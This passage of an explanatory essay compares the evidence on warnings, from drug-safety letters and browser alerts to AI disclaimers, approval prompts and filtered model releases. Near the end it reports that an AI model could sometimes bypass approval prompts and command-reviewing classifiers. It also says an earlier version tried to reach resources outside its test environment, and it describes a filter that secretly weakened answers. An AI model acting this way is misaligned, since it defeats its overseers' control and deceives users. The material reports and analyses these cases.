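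Two months later Janssen announced that it would end general sale of cisapride in the United States on 14 July 2000. Patients who met strict criteria and for whom nothing else worked could still get the drug through a limited-access programme. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe (2000), kept it on the market but narrowed its approved uses and required a specialist to make or confirm the diagnosis.

### Why other studies of cisapride found larger effects

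Three other studies of the cisapride warnings had results that look much better. Guo, Jones and colleagues followed 38,757 patients in *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs in a US Managed Care Population* (2000). Weatherby and colleagues used the pharmacy claims of a large New England insurer in *Contraindicated medications dispensed with cisapride* (2001). De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues studied about 30,000 Dutch patients in *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands* (2002). These patients' doctors and pharmacists had received a separate series of warnings. One of Guo's co-authors worked for Janssen, which also paid for the Dutch study.

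| Study | What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Smalley and colleagues | Users with any contraindication, whether a drug or a disease | Down about 2 users in 100 |
| Guo and colleagues | Cisapride prescriptions that overlapped with an interacting drug | Down 30% after June 1998 |
| Weatherby and colleagues | Interacting drugs dispensed on the same day as cisapride | Down 66% after June 1998 |
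| De Bruin and colleagues | Days on which cisapride users also took an interacting drug | Up from 40 to 63 per 10,000 days (1994–98), but down from 0.85 to 0.55 of the expected number |

The last three studies cover only interacting drugs. Interactions are easier to avoid, because a doctor can often prescribe a different antibiotic for a week. Heart disease lasts, so the doctor has to avoid cisapride altogether for a patient who has it. Smalley and colleagues also counted patients with heart disease.

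The percentages also have different bases. In Guo's data, only about 3.7 per cent of cisapride prescriptions overlapped with an interacting drug, so a 30 per cent fall removes roughly one prescription in 100. Smalley's fall of two users in 100 is at least as large in absolute terms, but it is a relative fall of only 3 to 8 per cent because it starts from a base of 26 to 60 per cent. This comparison is rough because prescriptions and users are different units, but the American studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

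Weatherby and colleagues counted same-day dispensing because they considered it the most direct sign of how prescribers responded, but it is a small part of the danger. In Guo's data, only 17 per cent of the overlapping prescriptions came on the same day, so a 66 per cent fall in those alone would have removed about 11 per cent of all overlaps. Weatherby and colleagues also found a smaller decline in drugs dispensed within two or four weeks of each other.

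The Dutch result is the strangest, since the risk seems to have gone up and down at once. De Bruin and colleagues worked out how often cisapride users would have taken an interacting drug if they had used such drugs as much as the general population did. That expected number more than doubled between 1994 and 1998, from 47 to 115 days per 10,000, as prescribing of these drugs grew. The growth was especially steep for clarithromycin, an antibiotic that doctors had begun to use against a stomach infection. By 1998 cisapride users were taking the dangerous combinations only about half as often as expected, which suggests that the warnings were doing something. They were also spending over half as many days again at risk as in 1994. The ratio measures the restraint of doctors and pharmacists, but the residual risk depends on the days. (Some patients may have stopped taking cisapride when they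 started the antibiotic, in which case the days at risk are an overestimate.)

The letters also do not account for all of the American declines. Weatherby and colleagues found that a letter sent with little publicity in October 1995 had no discernible effect, although Guo and colleagues found a 15 per cent fall after it. The 1998 letter went to more people and coincided with wide media coverage and an effort to alert the organisations that supply pharmacies with dispensing information. A pharmacist who sees an alert while filling a prescription is better placed to act on the warning than a doctor who has to remember a letter.

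### What experiments with product labels have found

Warnings "frequently, and some would say usually, fail to affect behavior", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004). But in *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997) pooled 15 experimental studies of product labels and found that the labels did promote safe behaviour overall, though the results varied a great deal. A later meta-analysis by Purmehdi covers 243 results from 66 papers, with 33,243 participants.

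The correlation between the presence of a label and the response its designers wanted was 0.24. If only one of two equal groups saw the label, and half of all participants responded as intended, this correlation would mean that 62 per cent of those who saw the label did so, compared with 38 per cent of those who did not. But the intended response could be noticing or remembering the label as well as obeying it.

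The correlation between labels and behaviour depended heavily on the kind of label. It was 0.39 for labels about using a product safely, such as an instruction to wear gloves with a chemical, and 0.18 for labels meant to make people cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes. One reason Purmehdi suggests is that people find the risk of a chemical burn more credible because the burn is immediate and fairly certain, while cancer is distant and many smokers know of someone who smoked all his life and reached old age. Another is that a person who wears gloves can still use the chemical, while a smoker who obeys the label has to give up cigarettes he has bought.

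The results also partly support the idea that people drop out step by step. For labels on cutting down or stopping, the correlations were 0.32 for attention, 0.37 for comprehension, 0.31 for recall, 0.22 for judgement and 0.18 for behaviour. For safe-use labels, the correlation for behaviour was higher than for any earlier step. The studies did not all measure the same people and labels, so this pattern does not rule out a strict chain of steps. The five-step calculation is useful for finding weak points, but it is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour.

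These averages may overstate how well warnings work, because Purmehdi's behaviour category includes intentions to buy or to quit, and people do not carry out everything they intend. Surveys produced a correlation of 0.14, against about 0.3 for experiments with a control group and for field experiments. Individual results varied so much that the plausible range for the effect of adding a label runs from −0.20 to 0.68. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Warnings on sugary drinks could reduce consumer purchasing and consumption* describes a newer meta-analysis of 23 experiments that also found a benefit, with warnings reducing purchases as well as intentions to buy. A supplier can conclude that labels can work but cannot assume that a particular label will.

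### Warnings in web browsers

Web browsers provide better evidence about real choices, because their makers can record what people do when they see a warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in the spring and early summer of 2013. The warnings concerned malware (software that can damage or take over a computer), phishing sites (which trick people into giving away passwords), and sites whose identity the browser could not verify from their security certificate. Each warning filled the page, and the user could leave or click through to the site.

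| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Almost all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so they kept people away from a dangerous site 77 to 93 per cent of the time. This is far better than the one-third success rate expected from five steps that each work 80 per cent of the time. A warning that fills the whole page is hard to miss, which nearly removes two of the steps. It is also partly a guard, because the site stays closed unless the user overrides the warning. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study by Egelman and others in which simulated phishing attacks succeeded against 90 per cent of Internet Explorer users who saw a warning that did not interrupt them, but only 45 per cent of those who saw one that did.

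Certificate warnings did worse, and false alarms are a likely reason. A browser usually cannot distinguish an attack from a harmless but badly configured site, and earlier research had found that 20 per cent of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false warning. Many people who clicked through were therefore right to do so. This means Chrome's 70 per cent click-through rate is not a failure rate, although a real attack produces the same warning page.

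People also seemed to pay less attention to the certificate warnings they saw most. In Chrome, the most common kind warned of a certificate from an unrecognised issuer. These made up 56 per cent of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 82 per cent of them. Warnings about expired certificates made up 18 per cent, and users clicked through 57 per cent of those. Users also clicked through the most common kind faster. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, though they mention that the difference may instead arise because an expired certificate surprises people when the site worked normally on their last visit.

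Chrome's higher rate partly reflects how the two browsers counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50 per cent in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome for the same behaviour. Chrome also did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they would probably have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

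The malware warnings show how people can disbelieve a warning even when it is accurate. Chrome's click-through rate for them varied between 11 and 25 per cent from week to week, while Firefox's hardly changed. Akhawe and Felt think advertisements caused the difference. When a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, Chrome showed a warning, which people who trusted the site may not have believed. Firefox blocked the advertisement without showing a warning, so its users had no decision to make.

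Technical expertise did not reliably make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users, who probably know more about computers than most, clicked through 35 per cent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 per cent for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. All these figures come from people who had agreed to share their data, and the Firefox certificate figure is based on only about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions. The figures also measure only clicks, so they don't show how many people lost money or data.

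### What makes a warning effective

The cisapride warnings and the browser's malware warnings both identified a specific hazard, which lets readers recognise when the warning applies to them. However, specific information only helps if people see it. Chrome described the certificate error in the main text of its warning, and click-through rates differed by up to 24 percentage points between kinds of error. Firefox gave the details in a second window, which people reached after they had begun to override the warning, and the kind of error made little difference to click-through rates. Chrome users rarely followed the link to further explanation, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6 per cent of certificate warnings.

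The two cases differ more clearly in timing. Wogalter and colleagues advise placing a warning close to the hazard in time and space. The browser page appears as someone is about to enter the site, whereas a doctor might receive a letter about cisapride months before seeing a patient who should not take it. A check at the pharmacy would have been much better timed. Guo's data suggest that it could have caught nearly all the dangerous drug combinations, since both drugs came from the same pharmacy in 97 per cent of overlapping prescriptions.

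People also need an easy alternative to the risky action. In an experiment that Wogalter and others published in 1989, a sign warning that a door was broken and could injure people had almost no effect unless another door was a few feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball increased the use of goggles only when goggles were available right beside the courts. Leaving a suspicious website is usually easy. Avoiding the risks of cisapride was harder for some patients than for others. De Bruin and colleagues say that clarithromycin and the antifungal drug fluconazole both had equally good substitutes, so doctors could have avoided combining either with cisapride, but a patient with heart disease had to do without cisapride.

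The remaining condition, a low rate of false alarms, is the hardest to meet when failures are rare. If one conversation in 10 million fails severely, a detector as accurate as the imaginary classifier for users in crisis would give about 100,000 false warnings for every true one, and users would soon learn to dismiss them. A supplier can do better by showing warnings in recognisable situations where caution takes little effort, instead of trying to predict the failure itself. For example, a chatbot could show a warning to call the doctor only when somebody asks about stopping a prescribed drug. The chatbot's advice will usually have been sound anyway, but the call is still worth making and the user loses little by making it.

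## Warnings on AI products

A reminder to call the doctor before stopping a drug is one kind of warning an AI product can give. Four kinds are common, and they differ in how much the user learns about a particular answer or action.

| Form | Example | What the user learns | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | A line near the text box that the chatbot can make mistakes | Some answers are wrong | Check every answer, or guess which ones need checking |
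| Caveat inside an answer | A sentence advising the user to ask a doctor before changing a dose | This subject is risky | Ask somebody qualified before acting |
| Signal of uncertainty | Doubtful figures highlighted in red | Which parts of the answer are more likely to be wrong | Check those parts |
| Approval prompt | A coding agent asks before it deletes files | What the agent is about to do | Refuse |

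Like a browser's full-page warning, an approval prompt is also partly a guard, because the agent does nothing until the user agrees.

### The cost of checking every answer

A standing notice does not identify which answers are wrong, so a user who takes it literally has to check every answer, which uses up the time the chatbot saves. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had 90 people choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, using either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. A choice took 1.6 minutes on average with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with the search engine. Someone who used the AI tool and then repeated the whole search would need about five minutes, which is longer than using the search engine alone.

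Few people do this, and those who don't usually lose nothing. On four routine choices, users of the AI tool were right about as often as users of the search engine. The fifth choice included a car whose cargo space the AI tool tended to get wrong. Only 47 per cent of the AI tool's users chose correctly, against 93 per cent of the search engine's users. Of the 30 people who asked the AI tool a single question about this choice, 23 got a wrong answer, and all 23 followed it. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

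Users who check only the answers that look wrong may miss errors, because even experts find wrong answers hard to recognise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. Users come to trust a chatbot in the same way when it is nearly always right.

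People question some AI answers in ordinary use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from conversations that people had shared publicly or donated for research. Of the user replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7 per cent asked for support or disputed the answer. Users may also have checked answers elsewhere without mentioning it, and the figure does not show whether they questioned the answers that warranted it.

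The chatbots rarely made their answers easy to check. By the researchers' automated count, 31.9 per cent of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 per cent included a web address. The first figure is probably too high, and some links may be missing from the records. The lack of links matters because earlier experiments, as summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), found that sources people can check reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations tend to increase reliance on all answers, right or wrong.

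### More detailed notices

A supplier can add detail to a warning if a bare notice gives people too little information. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes, under a mock chatbot that answered five health questions. The others first read a series of cards, each describing one risk and giving an example of a conversation where it arose. Some of them also read cards about how chatbots produce their answers.

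The cards lowered people's average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 among people who saw the cards and 3.97 among those who saw only the notice, a difference that could be due to chance.

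This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because confident people are not necessarily skilled. Among people who saw only the notice, those who knew least about AI were the most confident, and a good warning should perhaps have made them less confident. The experiment did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The cards did make people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but did not change their preference for a chatbot as company when lonely.

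### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a useful test of whether well-known warnings work, because the hazard is specific and the person who fails to check for it may be penalized. Chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents, but anybody with access to a law library can easily look up whether a case exists. After an early scandal over invented citations, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called that hope naive.

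Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. It contained 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison wrote. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number at about 712 that December. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Penalties have grown too. A federal court in Oregon imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on one lawyer, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*.

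These counts do not show what share of people ignore the warnings. Far more people probably use AI to write court filings now than in 2023, and judges and opponents now know to look for invented cases, so the count could rise even if most users check carefully. Many of those caught are not lawyers. Of 50 cases that Charlotin lists from two weeks in November 2025, 29 involved people representing themselves, 19 involved lawyers, and the other two involved an expert witness and a judge.

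The numbers show that a considerable number of errors remain despite famous warnings and heavy penalties, even among professionals. Some people also repeat the mistake when they check. One plaintiff in Charlotin's list asked the court for permission to file an index verifying his citations, and the index contained more invented ones. Specialised products do not remove the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which AI legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false information at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. It also mentions a new American court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Such a rule makes checking a duty but still relies on the filer to do it.

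### Caveats inside answers

A caveat inside an answer is better timed than a notice at the edge of the screen, and the supplier can fit it to the subject. In medicine, explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or cannot give medical advice have nearly disappeared. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each three times. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3 per cent for 2022 to 12.4 per cent for 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025.

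The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rates behind the averages also differ widely between suppliers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, still included a disclaimer in 57.2 per cent of its answers. For questions about medical images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6 to 1.05 per cent, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with its results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model with rates between 26 and 69 per cent. Sharma and colleagues accessed all the models through developer interfaces, so the results may not match what people see in the consumer apps.

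How much safety was lost depends on what the disclaimers did. Most users already know that a chatbot is not a doctor. Advice to consult a doctor is more useful than a reminder of this because the reader can act on it, but Sharma and colleagues deliberately left such advice out of their count, so their figures do not show whether it has declined. The disclaimers were also badly placed even in 2022. They appeared in 80.7 per cent of answers about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of answers about drug safety and interactions, so somebody who asked about stopping epilepsy medication would have been unlikely to see one.

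An experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, suggests that a caveat can help a little. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the reasoning questions, the researchers chose advice that was wrong half of the time. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify it.

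On the reasoning questions, this reminder made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. It had no such benefit for the jars. Even on the reasoning questions, the groups' final scores did not differ measurably. Across all groups, people got 46 per cent correct. They could have got 62 per cent if they had given the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

The test conditions also favored the caveat. Each participant saw the reminder at most four times, and on the reasoning questions it was warranted half of the time. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last with long use. In another experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students played clinicians classifying tissue samples, and a warning made them less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Biswas and Lin found that users in real conversations were somewhat more likely to question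 an answer if it included a suggestion to check it. But chatbots may make that suggestion mostly when an answer is already doubtful, so the suggestion may not be the cause.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. A chatbot that always takes the user's side can do harm without stating anything false. A user can't look up whether they treated a friend badly in the way a lawyer can look up a citation.

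Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a label protects people. They recruited people who had been in a personal conflict, for example over excluding somebody, and had each discuss it with a version of GPT-4o over eight messages. They had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. The final sample was 2,610 people, and they had registered their analysis plan in advance.

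One group saw no label. The others had a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The basic banner stated that the chatbot was AI, not human. The flattery banner stated that it was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The harm banner added that such behaviour had damaged people's relationships and well-being.

The table compares each group with the people who saw no label. It reports each difference as an effect size (Cohen's d), which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary.

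| Outcome | Basic banner | Flattery banner | Harm banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
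| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The flattery and harm banners reliably lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but only slightly. The largest effect in the table was −0.18, which means that about 57 per cent of people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw that banner (assuming a bell curve). No banner reliably changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or their willingness to apologise, make amends or change. People also felt just as understood and cared for with a banner as without one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, which a warning about the chatbot's accuracy does not affect.

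The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The harm banner's estimated effect on people's belief that they were right (−0.09) is almost as large as its effect on their trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11), but only the effect on trust is statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval for the effect on belief runs from −0.20 to 0.02, so it includes both zero and reductions larger than 0.15, which the team had chosen beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. The evidence on repairing the conflict is firmer. The harm banner's interval for that outcome ends at +0.09, below that threshold, so a worthwhile benefit is unlikely.

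The experiment has other limits. Everybody talked to the flattering chatbot, so it cannot show how much the flattery influenced people and therefore how much a label could have helped, although earlier experiments had found that flattery makes people less willing to repair conflicts. It measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not what they later did. It also tested flattery and not factual error. A label about factual errors might work better, because users can look facts up. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether notices about mistakes are similarly weak, but they cannot answer this from their data.

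### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

The basic banner resembles a warning that several American states now require on companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain a relationship with the user. California (SB 243) and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Oregon passed one in March 2026. Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, describes Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027 and is more prescriptive than some of the earlier laws. The law requires the chatbot to disclose that it is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, or every hour if the user is a minor.

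The basic banner had no detectable effect on any outcome that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, which is unsurprising if people already knew they were talking to software. Subramanian, a product designer, expects users to stop noticing the reminders, as they do with advertising banners. She also doubts that the problem is users not knowing they are talking to software. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. According to his mother's lawsuit, the site already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

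The experiment is weak evidence about these laws, because it tested short conversations about a conflict, while the laws are aimed at long-term attachments, especially among minors. A reminder in the third hour might also prompt somebody to stop for the night, which a banner that never changes cannot do. Besides requiring reminders, Washington's law forbids manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, such as encouraging secrecy from trusted adults, and requires companies to have procedures for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. These duties apply to the product's behaviour, so they don't depend on users acting on a notice.

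### Signals of uncertainty

An uncertainty signal is meant to fix the main problem with a standing notice by showing users where to look. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use an AI search tool to compare cars. For some, the tool highlighted in red any measurement that the model had generated with a probability of 50 per cent or less. On the comparison that the tool tended to get wrong, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53 per cent with red highlighting, and 58 per cent when the tool also marked the more certain figures in green. Choices improved mainly because people who saw red highlighting asked the tool again.

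The researchers designed the experiment so that the confidence signal would be informative. They gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first query on the hard comparison, so low confidence tended to coincide with error, and a second query gave the right figures. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, published in 2025, still stresses the importance of communicating uncertainty.

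Uncertainty displays work less well when the signal is less accurate or the question is harder to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with AI answers that were wrong half of the time. People saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. None of these displays reliably made people more accurate. Shading on words made them agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them search the web and open the supplied links less, as if reading the scores had replaced checking. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, because current models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

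In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words helped people reject bad advice on the reasoning questions, but they may also have followed good advice less often. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing an AI system's level of certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when that level was high.

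Such a signal can be worth having when errors are fairly common, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the signal flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones. By checking only the 114 flagged answers, the user finds 16 of the 20 errors with about a ninth of the work of checking every answer, even though only one flag in seven is correct. If only one answer in 10 million were wrong, however, false alarms would again far outnumber correct flags.

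Suppliers can also use an AI's uncertainty without displaying it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments on checking facts in AI-written sentences. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and extracts of evidence.

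Sending an AI's least confident cases to people may become less useful as AI improves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people on average, and sending them these cases raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The gain was small because the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which cases a person would do better on.

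### Approval prompts

An agent that uses approval prompts stops at a particular action and waits, so the user does not have to guess which output matters. The best published figures on these prompts come from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which the company published in August 2026, put the figure at 97 per cent.

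A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. To test how people respond to dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

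Anthropic wanted to use an automatic classifier that reviews each action instead. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught 6 of the 116 that it missed. If their catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Using both would have blocked 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, so on these figures human review added almost nothing to the classifier.

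Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files at risk, so developers may take more care with their own projects. But in real use, by June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A supplier who relies on approval prompts should also measure how many people disable them.

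Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Some of these rejections are surely matters of taste, and the figure does not show how many dangerous plans people catch. But plans arrive less often than commands and are easier to judge against what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the classifier handles routine commands, users will see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

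## Configurations that block or divert dangerous requests

The main advantage of a restricted configuration over a warning is that it works even when the user is not paying attention. The classifier that now reviews most of Claude Code's commands is one example. Something still has to recognise the danger, however, and the common ways of restricting an AI product differ in how hard that is.

| Method | Example | What the supplier's system must recognise | What can still go wrong |
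|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool or permission | An email assistant with no means of sending | Nothing | Harm through the remaining tools |
| Limit the length of a session | A chatbot that starts afresh after five questions | The number of questions | Failures early in a conversation |
| Block a topic | A chatbot that refuses requests about explosives | The topic, even in disguise | Failures on other topics |
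| Divert a topic to a weaker model | A chatbot that passes requests about hacking to an older model | The topic, even in disguise | Failures on other topics, and any harm the weaker model can do |
| Admit only vetted users | A version for approved laboratories | Who the user is | Misuse by approved users, and ordinary mistakes |

Removing a tool is still the most dependable method, but the supplier has to remove every other way of doing the same thing too. An agent with no email tool can send email if it can write and run any program.

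Limits are weaker if an agent can get around them. Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that a model released in September 2026 could still sometimes bypass approval prompts and the classifiers that review its commands. The previous version was more likely to try to reach resources outside its test environment when testers gave it an impossible task. A limit on an agent's actions or connections is therefore safest when the operating system or the network enforces it and the agent has no access to the settings.

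### Microsoft's limit on Bing chats

In February 2023 Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within about a week, people were publishing strange conversations with it. In one, which Prakash (2023) cites from the Washington Post, the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when the user turned out to be a journalist. On 17 February Microsoft announced a limit of five questions per session and 50 per day, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*.

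Microsoft does not seem to have understood the behaviour well. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports the company's explanation that lengthy sessions tend to "confuse the underlying chat model". Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* notes its admission that it "didn't fully envision" how people would use the chatbot. But a supplier can limit the length of conversations without knowing why a model misbehaves, as long as it knows that the misbehaviour mostly comes late in a conversation. A simple counter can then enforce the limit more reliably than a classifier can detect dangerous questions.

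The limit probably inconvenienced few people. Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic* quotes Microsoft as saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. But the limit could not prevent misbehaviour in the first five exchanges. The conversation with the journalist turned hostile after "several" questions, which may have been fewer than five.

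The daily limit instead reduced exposure. Five days after imposing the two limits, Microsoft raised them to 6 questions per session and 60 chats per day, and it planned to raise the daily figure to 100, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. Five days may be long enough to check on a fault that is common in long chats, but would reveal little about a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

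### One model as two products

The most prominent recent example of a restricted configuration is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026. Both products use the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws and can also do research biology. These abilities are useful to defenders and scientists, but also to people planning an attack. Anthropic therefore added filters to Fable, the public version. It lifted some of them in Mythos, which at first was available only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers in its Project Glasswing programme.

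Classifiers check whether each request to Fable concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. They also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable does not answer requests that the classifiers flag. At launch, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

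Diverting a flagged request to a weaker model is better than refusing it in one respect, because a student whose homework question sets off the biology filter still gets an answer. False alarms then do less harm, so the supplier can set the filter more cautiously. The method assumes that the weaker model's answers are safe enough for anyone to have.

In tests before launch, the filters were hard to beat. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Another outside tester sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. Anthropic's announcement does not give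 the number of requests, so readers cannot use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on how often Fable would comply.

Even a very accurate classifier has trouble with a request that is dangerous from one person and useful from another. A bank's security team and a thief may use exactly the same words to ask for help finding a hole in the bank's software. Vetting lets the supplier learn who is asking. It also lets the supplier lift some filters and keep others. Anthropic, for example, planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters for biologists but keep the cybersecurity filter. Vetting cannot prevent an approved user from later misusing the model or a thief from stealing an approved account, and it does not prevent the model's own mistakes.

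Fable initially also had a hidden restriction. When a request concerned building advanced AI, the system made Fable's answers worse without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. *Behold Mythos!*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes developers' angry reaction. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly replaced it with a visible refusal or diversion.

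Telling users when a filter has intervened matters for safety as well as fairness. An engineer who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best attempt and build something based on it. If the filter flags a harmless request by mistake, a user who isn't told won't know to report the error.

### The suspension and the stricter filter

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily suspended both models for everyone. A supplier can restrict access by type of user only if it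 can identify users of that type.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure had already received permission to use Mythos. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in the headline of *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

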